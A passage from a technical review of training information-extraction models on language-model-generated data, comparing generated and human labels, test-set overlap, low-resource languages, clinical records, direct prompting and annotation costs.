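SynthIE is the clearest case of a test that comes from the same process as the training data. Josifoski and colleagues trained students on texts written from Wikidata triples, then tested them on texts that a stronger OpenAI model wrote from more triples from the same sampler. They also annotated 360 Wikipedia texts from REBEL by hand and named this set REBEL Clean. For comparison, they trained a student of the same design on REBEL's distantly supervised data.

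| Student | Training data | Generated test, micro-F1 | REBEL Clean, micro-F1 | Generated test, macro-F1 | REBEL Clean, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 220 million parameters | REBEL | 34.6 | 62.2 | 13.9 | 33.3 |
| Base, 220 million parameters | Generated | 91.4 | 48.1 | 93.1 | 33.1 |
| Large, 770 million parameters | Generated | 93.0 | 61.3 | 95.0 | 51.0 |

Each of the two base models did better on the test that resembled its own training data. The student trained on generated data leads the other by 57 points on generated text but trails it by 14 on real text with human labels. Its precision on the real text is 53%, so nearly half of the triples it extracts there are wrong.

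Josifoski and colleagues reply that REBEL Clean is a biased test, because relabeling corrected the annotation errors but didn't change which texts were chosen. A few relations still account for most of the facts, so a model trained on REBEL can score well by learning only those. Many texts also contain information about entities that can't be linked to the knowledge base, which leads SynthIE's students to produce wrong triples.

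The macro-F1 scores, which give every relation equal weight, support the first point. The two base models score about the same on REBEL Clean, and the large model scores much higher, at 51.0. That is also higher than the 43.8 that REBEL's original labels score against the new annotations. But the team didn't train a large model on REBEL, so some of that lead may come from the model's size.

The second point is a weaker defence. Real text mentions many people and things that aren't in Wikidata, and inventing triples for them is a real fault that a test without such text can't reveal.

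The generated test is still useful for rare relations. REBEL's own test set has no examples of about 300 of the 888 relations, and 360 hand-labelled texts are too few to cover them. On the generated test, the REBEL-trained model scored close to zero on relations with fewer than 32 training examples, which make up 46% of all relations. The test is good evidence that this model performs badly on rare relations, but not that a SynthIE student would reach 91 on newspaper text.

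The SynthIE students also scored lower on test texts from code-davinci-002, the model that wrote their training data, than on texts from the stronger model (74.9 against 91.4 for the base student). The weaker model's texts matched their triples less well, so more of the test labels were wrong. Label noise in a generated test set can therefore lower scores even when the texts' stylistic similarity to the training data raises them.

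### Test labels that the student has already seen

A test with human labels can also be easier than it appears. A zero-shot test is meant to use entity types that the student was not trained on. But generated datasets have thousands of types, and *Familiarity* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) reports that these often include the ones in the test. In some datasets, including NuNER and PileNER, over 80% of the test types already appeared in the training labels.

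One study trained GLiNER separately on five datasets, for the same number of steps each, and tested the models on the seven benchmarks used in the UniversalNER and GLiNER papers. The models generally did better on entity types that were in their training data, and F1 rose by about 4 to 8 points for every tenfold increase in the number of training mentions.

Counting exact matches isn't enough, because "human" is good preparation for "person". The study therefore proposes a score, also called Familiarity, which works as follows for each test type:

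1. An embedding model measures the similarity between the test type's name and every training type's name, from 0 to 1.
2. Each similarity is repeated once for every training mention of that type.
3. The 1,000 highest values are averaged, with a weight of 1/k for the value in position k.

Suppose the test type is "person", the training data has two mentions of "human" with a similarity of 0.8 and many of "location" with 0.3, and only the top three values count. The score is

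(0.8 + 0.8/2 + 0.3/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.71

The average over all test types describes the dataset.

| Training data | Source of the labels | Familiarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | Knowledge base | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | Knowledge base | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| PileNER | GPT-3.5 | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| NuNER | GPT-3.5 | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| NuNER, then AskNews | Language models | 0.899 | 58.5 |

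The datasets differ in many other ways, including how densely they are labelled, so the table alone doesn't show that overlap causes the higher scores. To test this more directly, Golde and colleagues trained students on parts of NuNER that differed in how familiar their types were. F1 was 45.8 with the most familiar types, 33.6 with a middle group and 28.0 with the least familiar. With PileNER, the most familiar types also gave the highest F1 (45.8), but the least familiar did slightly better than the middle group (33.3 against 30.8).

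Because of this overlap, an average over these seven benchmarks is weak evidence of how well a student handles a type that is really new, such as a part number in a repair manual. The overlap also affects comparisons between methods, since a new dataset can raise the score just by using more of the benchmarks' type names. It doesn't make the students less useful, because someone who wants to find people in text benefits from a student that has seen thousands of them.

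### What breaks each loop

A model that learns from its own output needs information it didn't produce. Human labels in every round, as in S2ynRE, are the strongest source, and real text, relation descriptions and names from a knowledge base also help. More samples from the same model don't add such information. The first test of any self-training method is whether it beats the same model without the self-generated examples. In the DocIE task, this comparison would have shown whether the labelled articles were worth making.

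A judge should be checked against a sample that people label without seeing the generated labels or the judge's verdicts. This sample supplies the two rates in the correction formula and reveals entities that every model missed. It should contain enough wrong labels to estimate what share of them the judge catches. If only 6% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 includes about 12 wrong ones, so it's better to draw extra labels from those the judge flagged and weight the results to account for this. Adding a judge from another model family is sensible, but both families can misread a guideline in the same way.

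A generated test set needs to be paired with a human-labeled set of real texts, taken from the documents the student will process. Even a small human-labeled set can expose a serious problem. With 360 texts, the 95% interval for SynthIE's base student was about ±3.4 points. With 36 texts, it would widen to roughly ±11, still far smaller than the 43-point difference between the student's two test scores. The generated set can then cover rare relations that the human-labeled set lacks, with the two scores reported separately. Claims that a student can handle unseen types should also be supported by separate results for types with and without close matches in the training data.

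## When generated data beats human labels or direct prompting

A project that doesn't generate training data can label a small set by hand, use labels from a related language, or prompt a language model for every text. Generated data tends to work better when the project has no human labels and its texts are too numerous or too private to send to a hosted model. Even a modest number of human labels can make generated data the worse choice. The SynthIE results showed that only tests on human-labelled text can determine which approach works better.

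### Languages with little labelled text

Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, compared generated and human data for NER in 11 languages. They gave GPT-4.1 ten random labelled sentences and asked for 20 new ones with labels, then repeated this 250 times per language. About 83% of the output was usable.

The student model, XLM-RoBERTa-large, was trained either on sentences in the target language alone or first on NER in a related language, such as Igbo for Yoruba, and then on the target language. Researchers call the second setting cross-lingual transfer. The table gives F1 on human-labelled test sets for the seven languages whose training data was also labelled by people.

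| Language | Generated sentences | Human sentences | No transfer, generated | No transfer, human | Transfer, generated | Transfer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 4,187 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Kinyarwanda | 2,683 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Igbo | 3,473 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Swahili | 2,619 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Danish | 4,112 | 4,383 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
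| Swedish | 4,215 | 4,303 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Slovak | 4,508 | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

In the first three rows, thousands of generated sentences beat 100 human-labeled ones only when the student was trained without transfer. With transfer, the 100 human-labeled sentences won by 4 to 21 points. Perhaps the student had already learned from the related language what a name looks like, so a few correct examples were enough to adapt it. With 5,000 human-labeled sentences, the student scored around 0.8 in all three languages even without transfer, far higher than with any generated set.

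Kamath and Vajjala's conclusion that a little human data plus transfer always does better is slightly too strong. In an earlier version of their study, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the generator, 4,761 generated sentences gave an F1 of 0.56 after transfer to Yoruba, compared with 0.50 for 100 human sentences. But a lead of a few points means little, because scores varied a lot between the two versions. Without transfer, 4,303 human-labelled Swedish sentences gave 0.58 in one and 0.87 in the other.

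On the other hand, the comparison favours the generated data. The 250 prompts given to GPT-4.1 had ten sentences each, so they could have included up to 2,500 different human-labelled sentences. A project with only 100 labelled sentences would have to reuse the same sentences across prompts, which would probably make the output less varied.

Some projects may not need data in the target language. The student trained on a related language usually scored lower after further training on generated sentences, except for Yoruba and Swahili.

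Where no human labels exist, the usual alternative is automatic labelling. WikiANN, which was built this way from Wikipedia links, covers all 11 languages. With 1,000 Swahili sentences from each source and no transfer, the student scored 0.74 on generated data and 0.50 on WikiANN. In Swedish, it scored 0.69 with 4,215 generated sentences and 0.36 with 20,000 from WikiANN. WikiANN gave better results in Slovak, where it had over four times as much data, and in most comparisons for the four Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu).

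### Biomedical abstracts

Early results made generated data look much better than prompting. Tang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Does Synthetic Data Generation of LLMs Help Clinical Text Mining?*, used ChatGPT to generate training sentences. For NER, they asked for 30 sentences containing each disease or chemical name they had taken from existing training sets. For RE, where the student model only had to classify whether a sentence links a gene to a disease, each prompt contained three positive and three negative examples from 100 that the team had picked by hand. This produced about 6,400 sentences per dataset.

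The table gives the F1 of ChatGPT without examples, and of BioBERT, a small biomedical model, on subsets of the test data.

| Task and dataset | ChatGPT directly | BioBERT, generated data | BioBERT, original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER, NCBI Disease | 37.9 | 51.5 | 86.1 |
| NER, BC5CDR diseases | 24.5 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| NER, BC5CDR chemicals | 7.7 | 76.6 | 91.7 |
| RE, GAD | 78.0 | 89.0 | 88.1 |
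| RE, EU-ADR | 73.7 | 78.4 | 83.7 |

The students beat ChatGPT on every dataset, but the NER baseline was very weak. Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a B, I or O tag for each word, a format that language models handle badly. When Ye and Mitchell gave GPT-4o one labelled example and asked it to mark entities in the text, it scored 67.0 on NCBI Disease, compared with 51.5 for Tang and colleagues' 2023 student. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different amounts of data.

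For relation extraction, the generated data seems to match the original training data on GAD, but GAD's original labels are noisy and partly automatic. To get a reliable score, three annotators relabelled 200 test sentences for each dataset. A 0.9-point lead on 200 sentences could easily be due to chance.

The method kept patient text away from ChatGPT, which was one of its aims. But the test sentences came from published research, so the scores don't show how well the trained models would work on hospital notes.

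The results were closer in Ye and Mitchell's newer experiments on MedMentions, the dataset with 21 entity types. They had language models label the training abstracts, then trained BioLinkBERT, a small biomedical model, on those labels. With GPT-4o's labels, about half of which were wrong, BioLinkBERT scored 0.494, compared with 0.457 for GPT-4o itself. With Mistral's labels it scored 0.521, compared with 0.509 for Mistral itself. With human labels it scored 0.632.

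They also measured how many human labels a student needs before it beats prompting. Mistral received ten examples per prompt, chosen from a small pool of labelled abstracts, and the student trained on the same pool.

| Labelled abstracts | Mistral, prompted | PubMedBERT, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.433 | 0.370 |
| 40 | 0.449 | 0.411 |
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.502 |

Mistral stayed ahead up to about 60 MedMentions abstracts, or about 2,700 annotations at about 45 per abstract. The test covered only 40 abstracts.

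Ye and Mitchell suggest that projects without labels could use a language model to make their first training set. The most direct test would have been to train a student on labels that Mistral produced from a pool of 20 abstracts, but they didn't do this. In the experiment with MedMentions labels above, the prompt examples came from a full human-labelled training set.

### Health records that can't leave the hospital

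In 2025, Šuvalov, Lepson and colleagues, in *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models*, tested generated data on real patient records in Estonian. Their pipeline keeps the records on site:

1. A small GPT-2 model trains locally on about 10 million medical texts from 200,000 people.
2. It writes 10,000 new texts about breast cancer patients.
3. A program compares each new text with the training data and discards close copies, including those with a few words changed.
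4. GPT-4 labels the remaining texts from a prompt with five examples.
5. An XLM-RoBERTa student trains on these labels and then processes real records locally.

The program discarded almost 60% of the generated texts. Without this step, the team might have sent passages from real records to an outside service. The filter lowers that risk, but a text that passes it could still reveal something about a patient in different words.

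One medical expert labelled 300 real documents for the test, and a second labelled them independently. The first two rows of the table use those documents. The last two rows compare labels from GPT-4 and Llammas, a local 7-billion-parameter model adapted to Estonian, with an expert's labels on 500 generated texts.

| Labels compared | Drugs, F1 | Procedures, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student against first expert | 0.69 | 0.38 |
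| Second expert against first expert | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 against expert | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Llammas against expert | 0.65 | 0.25 |

For drugs, the student agreed with the first expert almost as well as the second expert did. For procedures, agreement was low for both. The experts had received only the names of the entity types, and they often disagreed about how much of a phrase to include, such as whether to include the part of the body. Clearer guidelines might have raised all of these scores.

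Šuvalov and colleagues cite F1 scores of about 0.9 for drugs and 0.7 for procedures from English student models trained on human labels. They didn't train an Estonian student on human labels, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the generated data. Their scores also peaked at 2,000 texts for drugs and 1,000 for procedures, and they picked these sizes using the test results.

Weng and colleagues' more recent clinical study of negation found a smaller gap, about 0.02 F1 with enough training reports, though its task is narrower.

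Evidence from the wider biomedical literature is hard to combine. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, examined 59 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2020 and April 2025. They counted the methods and checks the studies used but didn't pool scores, so the review gives no average benefit from using generated data. Going by its tables, 11 of the studies concern information extraction. Fifty of the 59 generated English data, and only 12 tested whether their method protects privacy, although privacy is one of the main reasons for generating medical text.

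### Relation extraction against newer models

The small models that outscored GPT-5.4 in Christou and Tsoumakas's study were trained, for general text, on up to 200,000 benchmark examples. The labels came from people or knowledge bases, not a language model, so the results aren't evidence that generated data works.

The study is more useful for showing what prompting can do. The table gives micro-F1 scores on five benchmarks with human-labelled test sets. The two large models received the list of relations but no examples, while the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa was trained on each benchmark's own data.

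| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RoBERTa, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 0.531 | 0.445 | 0.645 |
| SemEval | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.870 |
| Re-DocRED | 0.559 | 0.523 | 0.713 |
| CoNLL04 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Biographical | 0.832 | 0.725 | 0.906 |

RoBERTa outscored GPT-5.4 on all five benchmarks, by 7 to 16 points on the four other than CoNLL04. Its perfect score on CoNLL04 is weak evidence of an advantage, because the types of the two entities determine the relation in that dataset, and RoBERTa was given the types.

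Christou and Tsoumakas kept the prompts minimal and left GPT-5.4 at its default setting, which uses no reasoning. They counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the benchmark's label exactly. Definitions, examples or more reasoning could well raise the scores, and both large models have since been superseded.

Even so, these scores are hard to beat with generated data. When Xu and colleagues added GPT-3.5's examples to eight human ones per relation, their student model scored at most 0.38 on TACRED, well below the 0.53 that GPT-5.4 reached with no examples. A modern generator would probably produce a better student, but a team with no labels can't assume that the student would beat prompting.

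Generated labels do matter in one part of the study, PG-Fiction, which contains passages from novels. GPT-4o labelled the relations in both the training and the test data, so scores there measure agreement with GPT-4o. The best literary model scored 0.749 on PG-Fiction, compared with 0.324 for GPT-5.4. On Biographical, which has a human-labelled test set, the same model led by only 0.917 to 0.832. PG-Fiction therefore accounts for about five sixths of the model's 25-point average lead on literary text. GPT-4o also used 90 relation names that aren't among the 48 in the dataset's schema, and GPT-5.4 had little chance of matching them. Counting those as "no relation" raises GPT-5.4's score to 0.440, still far behind.

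### What each option costs

A worked example shows where the money goes. Suppose a project needs 5,000 labelled sentences and pays its experts $60 an hour. The other assumptions are:

- An expert takes 55 seconds per sentence, the pace implied by Ding and colleagues' estimate for relation labels.
- Writing and testing the guidelines takes 20 hours.
- Two experts each label the same 500 sentences for the final test.
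- A language model labels a sentence for $0.0024, the price that Mansuri and colleagues estimated for one report with GPT-4o.
- If the project uses generated labels, an expert also labels 100 sentences as examples for the prompt.

| Item | 5,000 human labels | 500 human labels | 5,000 generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Test sentences | $917 | $917 | $917 |
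| Prompt examples | – | – | $92 |
| Training sentences | $4,583 | $458 | $12 |
| Total | $6,700 | $2,575 | $2,221 |

Generated labels cost two thirds less in total than labelling everything by hand, but only $354 less than labelling 500 sentences, and the results for African languages suggest that 500 human-labelled sentences could train a better student. A project that has already paid for 500 human labels can also add 5,000 generated ones for another $12, train with and without them, and keep whichever student does better on separate human-labelled sentences.

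The language model accounts for about half a percent of the total cost of generated labels. A model ten times as expensive would add only $108, so it makes little sense to save money on the generator. Most of the remaining cost is for guidelines and test sentences, which a project needs with any method.

Prompting a model for every text avoids training a student, but costs more per text. By Mansuri and colleagues' figures, a student saves $2.24 for every 1,000 texts. If an engineer on the same hourly rate needs ten hours to build the student, the project has to process about 273,000 texts to recover the cost of that time and the $12 for labels. Training a student would therefore save money on an archive of millions of articles, but not on a clinic's few thousand reports.

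### How better generators change the choice

A stronger generator produces better labels, but it also gives better answers when prompted directly. Students rarely do much better than their generator, and ProgGen's best student only matched GPT-3.5. As models improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to train a student on their labels, but cost per text, speed and privacy remain reasons to do so. Speed can matter a lot for large collections. A fine-tuned Mistral model took nine hours to process the MedMentions test set, while the small BERT models took less than one.

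Merdjanovska and colleagues measured a gap of 9 to 17 points between student models trained on model-generated labels and those trained on clean labels. Better generators should also narrow this gap, but they can't close it alone, because even a very capable model needs instructions or examples to follow a project's labelling conventions.

A few human examples may help a strong generator more than a weak one. In Ye and Mitchell's tests, going from one example to ten raised GPT-4o's F1 on NCBI Disease from 0.670 to 0.745. Weaker models gained less or got worse at following the format.

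A newer model isn't always a better generator. Without transfer, Kamath and Vajjala's Danish student had an F1 of 0.79 with GPT-4.1's data and 0.60 with GPT-4 Turbo's, but the Malayalam student scored 0.25 with GPT-4.1's data and 0.64 with GPT-4 Turbo's. In Kannada and Tamil, GPT-4.1's data gave scores of 0.00, while GPT-4 Turbo's gave 0.65 and 0.56. The zeros seem more likely to come from misaligned labels or a failed training run than from GPT-4.1's weakness in those languages, but Kamath and Vajjala say only that the older model's overall lead is surprising. A project that changes its generator should train and test a student on a small batch of the new data before paying for more.

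Improvements in local models may matter most for private text. Šuvalov and colleagues invented patient records because they couldn't send real ones to GPT-4. A hospital that can run an accurate model on its own machines could label the real records instead, avoiding both the risk of leaking copied passages and the mismatch between invented and real text. Llammas was already within 0.10 of GPT-4 for drugs, though much worse for smoking and diseases.
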